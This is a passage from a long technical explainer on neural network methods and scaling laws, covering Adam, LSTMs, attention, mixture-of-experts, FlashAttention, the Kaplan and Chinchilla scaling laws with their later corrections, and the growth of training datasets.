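If the layers work best by passing their input through unchanged, training only has to push $F$ towards zero. The connection has no parameters and adds almost no arithmetic. It made almost no difference to the error at 18 layers, so tests on small networks alone would have missed its effect on accuracy. Kaiming He and colleagues then trained a network of 152 layers, and averaging several residual networks brought the five-guess error down to 3.57%. They doubted that shrinking gradients had caused the original problem, since batch normalisation kept the gradients from becoming too small, and they left the cause open.

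Choosing the learning rate was another source of trouble. Ordinary gradient descent uses a single rate for all parameters, and AlexNet's team lowered theirs by hand three times during training. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed a method that in effect gives every parameter its own:

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2,\qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\alpha\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}$$

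For a parameter $\theta$ with gradient $g_t$ at step $t$, $m_t$ is a running average of the gradient and $v_t$ is a running average of its square. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly the averages change, and the hats mark a correction for the averages starting at zero. If one parameter has a steady gradient of 10 and another has a steady gradient of 0.001, ordinary gradient descent would move the first parameter 10,000 times as far as the second. In Adam, the fraction is close to 1 for both, so each moves by about $\alpha$, typically 0.001. If a gradient keeps changing sign, $m_t$ stays near zero and the parameter hardly moves.

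Adam sets a separate step size for each parameter. This suits language, where most words are rare and the parameters tied to them seldom receive a gradient. On a set of film reviews, Adam learned much faster than gradient descent with momentum, a common variant that averages recent gradients. On handwritten digits, the two were about equally fast. Adam's drawback is that it stores two extra numbers for every parameter. Adam and its close variant AdamW became the usual choices for language models. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) lists one very large exception, the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, which Moonshot AI trained with Muon, a method that adjusts each grid of weights as a whole.

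### How an LSTM reads text

Text poses a problem that images of a fixed size do not. Sentences vary in length, and a word can depend on another one far back. Until 2017, the standard solution was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads one token at a time and carries a list of numbers, its memory, from each token to the next:

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot\tilde{c}_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

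The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. At token $t$, the network uses the token's numbers and the previous output $h_{t-1}$ to compute candidate content $\tilde c_t$ and three "gates", whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory $c_{t-1}$ is kept. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate enters the memory, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the new memory appears in the output $h_t$.

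After "the keys on the table", the next word should be "are", not "is". When the network reads "keys", it can set an entry in its memory to mark a plural subject. A forget gate near 1 and an input gate near 0 preserve that entry over the next three words, and at "table" the output gate lets it through to raise the probability of "are". The forget gate must stay very close to 1 to preserve the entry, because at 0.9 per token only half a percent of it would remain after 50 tokens.

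*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) used one LSTM to turn an English sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and another to write the French translation from that list. It scored 34.8 on BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how much a translation's wording overlaps with that of human translators. Reversing the order of the English words improved the result markedly. This put the first English words next to the first French ones, so the network had to carry them over fewer steps. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) found that an LSTM language model uses about 200 tokens of context, and that word order matters mostly among the nearest ones.

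An LSTM also leaves much of a GPU's capacity unused. It must process tokens in order because each step depends on the output of the previous one. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 consecutive steps, no matter how many arithmetic units the GPU has. Developers could process many texts in parallel, but with long texts the GPU soon ran out of memory.

### How attention works

Attention lets each token draw directly on any other. Translation systems had already added attention to LSTMs. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the LSTM and introduced the transformer, a network built around attention alone.

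The transformer multiplies each token's list of numbers by three grids of learned weights, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query describes what the token is looking for, the key what it offers to others, and the value the content it passes on. Stacking the queries, keys and values of all tokens as the rows of three tables $Q$, $K$ and $V$ gives

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

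where $d_k$ is the length of a key. $QK^T$ contains a score for every pair of tokens, namely the query of one multiplied entry by entry with the key of the other and added up. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total.

Consider the three tokens "the", "cat" and "sleeps", with these made-up numbers and $d_k=4$:

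| Token | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | any | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (10, 0) |
| cat | (0, 2, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 10) |
| sleeps | (1, 2, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (10, 10) |

The query of "sleeps" gives scores of 0 with "the", 4 with "cat" and 2 with itself. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}=2$ leaves 0, 2 and 1. Raising $e$ to these powers gives 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. The output is the weighted average of the values:

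$$0.09\,(10,0)+0.67\,(0,10)+0.24\,(10,10)=(3.3,\ 9.1)$$

Two thirds of the weight went to "cat", the subject of the verb. In a trained network this happens because gradient descent has adjusted the queries and keys to lower the loss. Without the division by 2, "cat" would have received 0.87. Scores tend to be larger when keys have more dimensions, so without the division the softmax would put nearly all the weight on one token, and its gradient would almost vanish.

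A model that predicts the next token must not use that token as input, so the program blocks all later tokens. "The" can then draw only on itself and outputs (10, 0). "Cat" scores 2 with both "the" and itself, gives each a weight of 0.5 and outputs (5, 5). None of the three outputs requires any of the others, so a GPU can compute them all at once. The link from "sleeps" to "cat" would still take a single step with 500 words between them. An LSTM has to process tokens in order and carry information through every word in between, and attention removes both limits in training. A finished model still writes text one token at a time, since each new token depends on the ones before it.

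Attention does not account for word order, so the transformer adds numbers that encode each token's position. Every layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Vaswani and colleagues used eight in their smaller model and found that using a single head lowered the score by 0.9 BLEU points. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both the attention and feed-forward parts have residual connections around them, each followed by a form of normalisation applied to one token at a time. The transformer, which the team trained with Adam, thus depended on several of the methods that had made image networks deeper.

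| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | Training FLOP, German | Training FLOP, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (LSTM) | 24.6 | 39.9 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ | $1.4\times10^{20}$ |
| ConvS2S (convolution) | 25.2 | 40.5 | $9.6\times10^{18}$ | $1.5\times10^{20}$ |
| ConvS2S, several models combined | 26.4 | 41.3 | $7.7\times10^{19}$ | $1.2\times10^{21}$ |
| Transformer, smaller | 27.3 | 38.1 | $3.3\times10^{18}$ | $3.3\times10^{18}$ |
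| Transformer, larger | 28.4 | 41.8 | $2.3\times10^{19}$ | $2.3\times10^{19}$ |

GNMT was Google's translation system. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019) describes it as having eight LSTM layers for reading and eight for writing. In German, the smaller transformer beat GNMT by 2.7 BLEU points with a seventh of the training compute. In French, the smaller transformer did worse than its rivals, and only the larger one set a record. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) gives the record score as 41.8 in the abstract and results table but 41.0 in the text. A score of 41.0 would fall just short of the combined ConvS2S models.

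The larger transformer trained for 3.5 days on eight GPUs. Vaswani and colleagues estimated its training compute from the hardware and got more than three times the $7.0\times10^{18}$ FLOP that Epoch AI found by counting operations. Their figures therefore include time when the chips were idle. Since an LSTM leaves chips idle more often, some of the transformer's advantage in the table probably comes from better use of the hardware, but the table does not show how much.

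### Using part of the network for each token

In the smaller transformer, a layer that reads the source sentence has about 2.1 million weights in its feed-forward network and 1.0 million in attention. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the feed-forward network with many separate ones, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. The idea is older than the transformer, and Vaswani and colleagues compared their results with those of a mixture-of-experts model from earlier in 2017.

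DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 256 experts in each such layer. A small part of the network, the router, scores all of them for each token and picks 8, as *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains, and one further expert processes every token. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the router's scores. The model has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter and token, so the cost per token is

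$$6\times(3.7\times10^{10})\approx2.2\times10^{11}\quad\text{instead of}\quad 6\times(6.71\times10^{11})\approx4.0\times10^{12}$$

or about an eighteenth. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) gives the number of training tokens as 14.8 trillion. Over the whole run, that makes $3.3\times10^{24}$ FLOP instead of $6.0\times10^{25}$.

The real saving in compute is smaller than eighteenfold, because a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) would normally do better at the same total size. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 beat Meta's dense Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks, although Llama uses 405 billion parameters for each token, 11 times as many. The two models also differ in data and training methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using experts.

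Many small experts work better than a few large ones. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) attributes this to the greater variety of combinations. If each token uses 2 of 16 experts, there are 120 possible pairs. If each expert is split into four and each token uses 8 of the 64 smaller experts, the amount of computation stays the same, but there are 4.4 billion possible combinations.

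Experts reduce arithmetic but not memory use, since all 671 billion parameters must be in memory in case the router picks them. Developers spread the experts over many chips, so each token's numbers must travel to the chips that hold its experts. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, their chips fall behind while the others wait, and the rarely used experts get little training. DeepSeek counters this by slightly lowering the scores of overloaded experts during training.

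### FlashAttention

Attention is also slower than its operation count suggests. A text of $n$ tokens has $n^2$ scores per head, or 100 million for 10,000 tokens. A GPU has a large, relatively slow memory and a very small, fast one next to its arithmetic units. The standard program writes the whole table of scores to the slow memory, reads it back to compute the softmax, writes the resulting weights to the slow memory, and reads those back to average the values.

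*FlashAttention* (2022) avoids most of this traffic by working through the text in blocks that fit in the fast memory. The softmax divides by a total over all tokens, which is unknown until the last block, so FlashAttention keeps running sums and divides at the end. In the example above, a first block with "the" and "cat" gives a total of $1+7.39=8.39$ and a sum of values of (10, 73.9). A second block with "sleeps" raises these to 11.11 and (37.2, 101.1), and dividing gives (3.3, 9.1) as before. The full program also rescales the sums as it goes to keep the numbers from becoming too large.

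FlashAttention computes attention exactly, and the memory it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square, as *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) notes. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) puts the speed-up at two to three times, although the arithmetic still grows with the square of the length. In the backward pass, FlashAttention recomputes the attention scores because that is faster than fetching them from memory.

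A gain of this sort raises utilisation, so the same chips perform more useful FLOP per day. It does not change how many FLOP a model needs to reach a given loss, whereas experts and better neurons reduce that number. More stable training increases how deep or large a network can usefully be.

| Change | Main benefit | Price |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Fewer FLOP | Hardly any |
| Batch normalisation | Stability, which permits faster learning | Each result depends on the rest of the batch |
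| Residual connections | Stability in deep networks | Hardly any |
| Adam | Stability, less tuning by hand | Two more numbers stored per parameter |
| Attention instead of an LSTM | Busier chips and direct links between distant tokens | Arithmetic grows with the square of the length |
| Mixture of experts | Fewer FLOP | More memory and more traffic between chips |
| FlashAttention | Busier chips | Some repeated arithmetic |

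### Designs of 2025 and 2026

The transformer has changed little since 2019. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Sebastian Raschka finds OpenAI's GPT-2, released that year, structurally similar to DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4. He describes most of the differences as refinements, such as a new way of encoding positions, attention heads that share keys and values, and a more efficient replacement for GELU (a smooth variant of ReLU).

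Sharing keys and values among heads saves memory when a model writes text, because the program stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them for each new one. According to Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of models with public designs, IBM's Granite 4.1 still needs 256 kilobytes per token even though it shares keys and values this way. That amounts to about 34 gigabytes for the longest text it accepts. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has over 50 times as many parameters but compresses the stored keys and values to just under 10 kilobytes per token.

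Mixture-of-experts designs have become standard in large open models. Every 2026 model in the gallery with more than 100 billion parameters uses one, and the largest dense model has 33 billion. The fraction of parameters used for each token has also shrunk, from 5.5% in DeepSeek-V3 to 3.7% in Kimi K3, a July 2026 model with 2.8 trillion parameters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their leading models, so the open models are only a guide to what the whole field does.

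Most of the recent experiments concern attention over long texts. Mistral's trillion-parameter model of October 2026 accepts about a million tokens, but each token draws on at most 2,048 earlier ones, chosen by a calculation that uses less compute than attention. Other developers have brought back a memory like the LSTM's. In Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, 45 of the 60 layers carry a fixed-size memory from token to token. The gates in these layers, unlike an LSTM's, do not depend on the previous output, so a GPU can process long stretches of text in parallel during training. The other 15 layers use attention and can still look up distant tokens exactly.

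A few designs from late 2026 run some of their layers more than once. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 sends each token through its middle 28 layers twice, so it has the depth of a 106-layer model but the parameters of a 78-layer one. This complicates outside estimates of training compute. Inkling 2 Mini, a smaller model of the same kind, has 26.4 billion parameters and uses 3.4 billion different ones per token. Some of these are used three times, so each token takes as much computation as 5.4 billion parameters used once. Using the total as $N$ in $6ND$ would overestimate the model's training compute almost fivefold, and using 3.4 billion would underestimate it by more than a third.

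## Scaling laws: how loss depends on model size, data and compute

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size, amount of training data or training compute. Training compute is roughly $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute who doubles the size of a model has to halve the number of tokens. Scaling laws help developers choose between a larger model and more training data.

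### Why a power law is a straight line

Most scaling laws are built from power laws:

$$L(x)=a\,x^{-b}$$

Here $x$ is whatever the developer increases, such as the number of parameters, and fitting determines the constants $a$ and $b$. Every tenfold increase in $x$ multiplies the loss by the same factor, $10^{-b}$. If $b$ is 0.1, that factor is 0.79. A loss of 4.0 then falls to 3.2 after one tenfold increase, 2.5 after two and 2.0 after three, so each step costs ten times as much as the last and gains less. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

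$$\ln L=\ln a-b\ln x$$

This is the equation of a straight line with slope $-b$ on a chart with logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal factors. A developer can train a few small, cheap models, draw the line through their losses and extend it to predict the loss of a model that would cost a thousand times more.

The line cannot go down forever, because even a perfect model could not predict with certainty the word after "she was born in" and would still have some loss. A more realistic formula adds a constant floor to the power law. On a log-log plot, the loss then flattens out, and only the loss minus the floor gives a straight line.

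### The first broad measurements

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu tested whether such lines exist in practice. They took subsets of large datasets, each about twice the size of the one before, with the largest hundreds of times the size of the smallest. For each subset, they searched for the model size that gave the lowest error. Error followed a power law in dataset size for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition.

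The slopes differed a lot between tasks. For models that predict the next word, $b$ was 0.066, so doubling the data cut the loss by only 4%. For image recognition it was 0.35, and the cut was 22%. Within one task, however, a better network design lowered the whole line but hardly changed its slope. In language modelling, for example, LSTMs with two and four layers and a quite different recurrent network all had almost the same slope.

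Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended the measurements at OpenAI to transformers and to a much wider range. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens and positions into numbers, and they trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Two of their laws were

$$L(N)=\left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076},\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

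The first applies when there is plenty of data, and the second when the model is large enough. According to the first, increasing the parameters from a million to a billion lowers the loss from 4.0 to 2.4, or the perplexity from about 55 to 11. The arrangement of the parameters mattered much less than their number. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size.

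Neither law has a floor. Kaplan and colleagues knew that one must exist, but saw no sign of it in their range.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put size and data into one formula. The team, at DeepMind, trained over 400 transformers with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

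$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the lowest possible loss, which an ideal predictor would reach by assigning each continuation its true probability. The second term is the loss added by having only $N$ parameters, which limits how much the model can represent. The third is the loss added by training on only $D$ tokens. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two terms, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow. The published values are $E=1.69$, $A=406.4$, $B=410.7$, $\alpha=0.34$ and $\beta=0.28$.

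DeepMind's largest language model at the time was Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives it a loss of

$$1.69+\frac{406.4}{(2.8\times10^{11})^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{(3\times10^{11})^{0.28}}=1.69+0.0521+0.2511\approx1.993$$

Almost all of the avoidable loss comes from the shortage of data. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore trained a new model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens:

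$$1.69+\frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}}=1.69+0.0835+0.1632\approx1.937$$

Chinchilla's smaller size raises the predicted loss by 0.03, and its extra data lowers it by 0.09. By the $6ND$ rule, Chinchilla's training took $5.9\times10^{23}$ FLOP and Gopher's took $5.0\times10^{23}$. With Gopher's compute, a 70-billion-parameter model would have trained on 1.2 trillion tokens and had a predicted loss of 1.944. The additional compute explains only about an eighth of the predicted difference in loss between the two models.

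A difference of just under 0.06 looks tiny, but the two models were clearly different in tests:

| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| 62 varied tasks (BIG-bench) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| Reading comprehension, harder set (RACE-h) | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 81.8% | 81.8% |
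| Perplexity on Wikipedia articles (lower is better) | 7.75 | 7.16 |

Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of the 57 exam subjects, and it needed much less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that the perplexity figures may overstate Chinchilla's advantage, because its larger training set is more likely to contain the test passages. Chinchilla was also trained with AdamW instead of Adam, on a slightly different mix of texts and with a modified token list. Some of its advantage may come from these changes, and the team had no other pair of models this large to compare.

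### Finding the best split

The formula also gives the best split of a budget. Adding 1% to the parameters costs the same compute as adding 1% to the tokens. The extra parameters lower the loss by about $\alpha$ percent of the size penalty, and the extra tokens lower it by about $\beta$ percent of the data penalty. At the best split the two gains must be equal, or it would pay to shift compute from one to the other:

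$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

For Gopher the left side is 0.018 and the right side 0.070, so additional data would have been worth four times as much as additional parameters. Combining the condition with $C=6ND$ gives

$$N\propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)},\qquad D\propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues report exponents of 0.46 and 0.54 from this method. They also tried two methods that do not need the formula. In one, they trained each model size for several lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. In the other, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of different sizes on each. For each budget, plotting loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models had too few parameters and the largest were trained on too little data. The lowest point on the curve marks the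 compute-optimal size. The two methods gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.49 for model size. Parameters and tokens should therefore grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter.

### Why the earlier advice favoured larger models

Kaplan and colleagues had recommended increasing model size much faster than data, with $N\propto C^{0.73}$ and $D\propto C^{0.27}$. Given a thousand times more compute, a developer following them would use 155 times as many parameters and only 6.5 times as many tokens, whereas under the Chinchilla rule both would grow about 32-fold. Kaplan and colleagues had seen that larger models reach a given loss after fewer tokens. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data", and concluded that the best use of a budget was to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levelled off.

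Developers followed the advice. GPT-3 and Gopher were each trained on about 300 billion tokens, and Microsoft and Nvidia trained a 530-billion-parameter model on 270 billion, or about half a token per parameter.

Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their laws could not hold indefinitely. As compute grows, their compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than their data law allows with the few tokens they recommended. They estimated that the two laws would conflict at about $10^{12}$ parameters and $8.6\times10^{23}$ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten. Gopher used $5.8\times10^{23}$ FLOP by DeepMind's count, which was already close to that amount of compute.

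Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, a plausible explanation that turned out to be mostly wrong. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule, 130 billion tokens long, for all models. Shorter runs stopped while the rate was still high, so they looked worse than they should have. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result and then changed the method one step at a time. They used over 900 training runs on two collections of web text, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters.

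| Method, with changes added in order | Exponent for $N$, OpenWebText2 | Exponent for $N$, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Count the last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and Adam for each model size | 0.518 | 0.497 |

The original method here corresponds to a raw exponent of 0.88, which Kaplan and colleagues lowered to 0.73 by estimating the results of training with smaller batches.

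The biggest correction is to count the last layer, which turns the network's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left it out of both model size and compute. This makes little difference for large models, but it omits about 90% of the computation in the smallest ones. Small models then look much smaller than they are, which makes the best model size seem to rise more steeply with compute than it does.

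During the warm-up at the start of training, the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. For small models, this was often longer than an entire efficient training run. The extra tokens they needed to finish the warm-up made the need for data appear to grow slowly as models got larger. The batches, of about half a million tokens, were also too big for small models, whose weights had been updated only a few hundred times by the point at which they were the best size for the compute used.

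Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run had little effect. The last row of the table uses a constant learning rate and still agrees with Chinchilla. Porian and colleagues found that lowering the rate reduces the loss but barely changes the best model size. The other explanation still appears in places, such as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which attributes the error to Kaplan and colleagues' use of the early part of training runs.

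Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. They took the Chinchilla formula, excluded the token tables from the parameter count, and simulated models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had used. The exponent came out at 0.74 to 0.78, whereas the original formula implies 0.46 to 0.51. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the tables. Pearce and Song treat the counting as the main cause, while Porian and colleagues found that it explains only part of the raw exponent. Both groups agree on the direction of the error, and all the faults they identified are worst in small models, which is why extrapolating from small models led to the wrong conclusions about large ones.

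### What was wrong with the Chinchilla fit

The Chinchilla paper had an error of its own. The published constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the paper's two other methods and the Chinchilla model itself point to 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to find out why. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered the size, compute and loss of 245 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the paper's charts. They left out five outliers and fitted the formula again:

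| Constants | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Refitted | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

The main problem was that the program DeepMind used to fit the constants stopped too early. It averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, which made further improvements look too small to continue. One of the lead researchers on the DeepMind paper confirmed this. Early stopping also explains why the published range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably used fewer than 500.

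DeepMind also rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which makes the data penalty about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens.

With the refitted constants, the predicted loss is 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, so Chinchilla's predicted advantage falls by more than half. The condition for the best split now holds almost exactly for Chinchilla, with both sides at about 0.028. With the published constants, the two sides were 0.028 and 0.046, which would have made even Chinchilla too large for its data. The correction therefore supports the advice of 20 tokens per parameter, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found robust.

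The floor is less certain. Chinchilla's loss was 0.25 above it according to the published constants, but only 0.16 above it according to the refitted ones. The constants also depend on one another, so a fit with a higher floor and a faster-shrinking penalty can predict nearly the same losses in the tested range. Estimating how far the loss can still fall is therefore much harder than deciding how to split a compute budget.

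### Why developers use far more data than the formula recommends

The Chinchilla rule minimises the loss for a given amount of training compute, but it doesn't include the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A model with $N$ parameters uses about $2N$ FLOP to read or write one token, so a model with half the parameters needs half as much compute per token.

Suppose a developer wants a model of 35 billion parameters to match Chinchilla's loss. By the refitted formula, the smaller model would need 3.65 trillion training tokens instead of 1.4 trillion. Training it would take $7.7\times10^{23}$ FLOP, 30% more than Chinchilla. But it would use $7\times10^{10}$ fewer FLOP on every token it processes after training, which would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. Beyond that point, the compute-optimal model would use more compute in total.

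In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), Sardana, Portes and colleagues added the cost of running a model to the Chinchilla formula and found that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer. They also trained 47 models and found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, though the gains at such high ratios were smaller than a formula fitted to typical ratios would predict.

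Developers had already moved in this direction. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 2 7B at about 290 tokens per parameter and Google's Gemma 2 9B at 889, although it mislabels these numbers as multiples of the recommended ratio. It also gives another reason to use small models, which is that when a model tries each question several times, a larger model needs more compute for every attempt. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the number of training tokens per active parameter in models with downloadable weights had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

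Alibaba's Qwen3-4B is a more extreme example. It has 4 billion parameters and trained on 36 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which is 9,000 tokens per parameter, or 450 times the recommended ratio. Its training took about $8.6\times10^{23}$ FLOP, more than Chinchilla's, even though the model is less than a seventeenth of Chinchilla's size. The refitted formula gives such a model a loss of 2.06, worse than Chinchilla's 1.97, and no amount of extra data would get it below 2.04. Alibaba accepted a higher loss than a larger model could have reached with the same compute, in return for a model that can run on a laptop.

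### What a scaling law leaves open

The figure of 2.06 does not predict Qwen3-4B's actual loss, because the formula describes models trained with DeepMind's text, token list and training method, and Alibaba used different ones. The unit of loss also differs, because it is measured per token. A model with longer tokens has more to predict at each step, so its loss per token will be higher even if it predicts a full page equally well. Loss also doesn't show which tasks a model can do, so determining whether a lower loss brings useful abilities requires separate evidence.

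Changing the training text can alter the best split between model size and data, as well as the loss. When Hoffmann and colleagues repeated their valley experiment on other text, the exponent for model size changed only slightly, from 0.49 to 0.53 on computer code and 0.50 on another collection of web pages. Their experiments also used less than one full pass through the data, so the formula does not cover developers who run out of new text and have to repeat it.

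Better methods can lower the whole loss curve, as Hestness and colleagues saw with network designs. The base version of Qwen3-4B beat the 7-billion-parameter model of Alibaba's previous generation on more than half of the tests in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. A law fitted to the older generation would not have predicted this, because it assumes that data and methods stay the same. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls a scaling law a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

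The form of the equation is also a choice. In the Chinchilla formula, more data lowers loss by the same amount for small and large models. *Skaling* (2026) uses a formula in which the effects of size and data can depend on each other. On one set of training runs, this formula's error in predicting the loss of models larger than those used to fit it was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's.

Predictions are most reliable close to the tested range. Porian and colleagues fitted their law to runs of up to $2.6\times10^{19}$ FLOP, then trained one model with three times as much compute, and its loss fell within the predicted trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that laws hold even for models of a few million parameters if researchers tune the training carefully, but advises caution in extending them. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that the further researchers extend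 the line, the more a small error in its slope affects the prediction. Hoffmann and colleagues extended their law from a largest budget of $3\times10^{21}$ FLOP in their valley experiment to Gopher's budget, which was about 190 times larger. Chinchilla's results justified this extrapolation, but the team also noticed that the line for the best model size bent slightly downwards at high compute, so the best size for still larger budgets may be smaller than their law predicts.

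## Training data: more text, better filtering and limits on supply

The choice of training text makes a large difference, and good text is in limited supply. The Chinchilla formula counts all tokens as equally useful and sets no limit on their supply.

### From a million photographs to 36 trillion tokens

In 2012 AlexNet trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, and the cat detector on 10 million video stills. Language models of the time used little text; Epoch AI's table of dataset sizes lists one from September 2012 with 27 million words. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of that dataset, has about 9 billion tokens. GPT-3's dataset in 2020 had about 500 billion tokens, although the training run processed only 300 billion. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022, Meta's Llama 3 on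 15 trillion in 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 36 trillion in 2025.

Epoch AI finds that language datasets have grown by a factor of 3.7 a year. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) estimates a factor of 2.4, based on about 80 large language models published between 2010 and 2024. The result depends heavily on the starting point, since growth from GPT-2 to Qwen3 is about 3.7 times a year but growth from GPT-3 to Qwen3 is only 2.4. Under the Chinchilla rule, tokens should grow with the square root of compute, or about 2.1 times a year. Actual growth was faster, which fits with developers training small models on far more data than the rule recommends.

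The individual figures are rougher than they look. Epoch AI's table lists 370 billion for GPT-3, apparently after converting tokens to words at 0.75 words per token. It also lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, far out of line with the 23 trillion for a smaller model released the same day. Token counts also depend on how a program splits the text. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that the language model's 12.5 trillion tokens would be more than 15 trillion with any of the other token lists compared.

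Comparing images with tokens is harder still. Our World in Data explains that no unit of dataset size works for every kind of data, so Epoch AI typically counts the smallest unit that triggers an update of the model, such as a picture or a token. Each of the cat detector's 10 million stills consists of 120,000 numbers (200 by 200 pixels in three colours). That makes 1.2 trillion numbers in total, more than twice GPT-3's token count, but neighbouring pixels are mostly alike, so most of those numbers add little information. A labelled photograph gives the network one right answer, while a text of 1,000 tokens gives it about 1,000. Qwen3's token count is 3.6 million times the cat detector's image count, but that ratio doesn't measure how much more there was to learn.

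### From a web crawl to a training set

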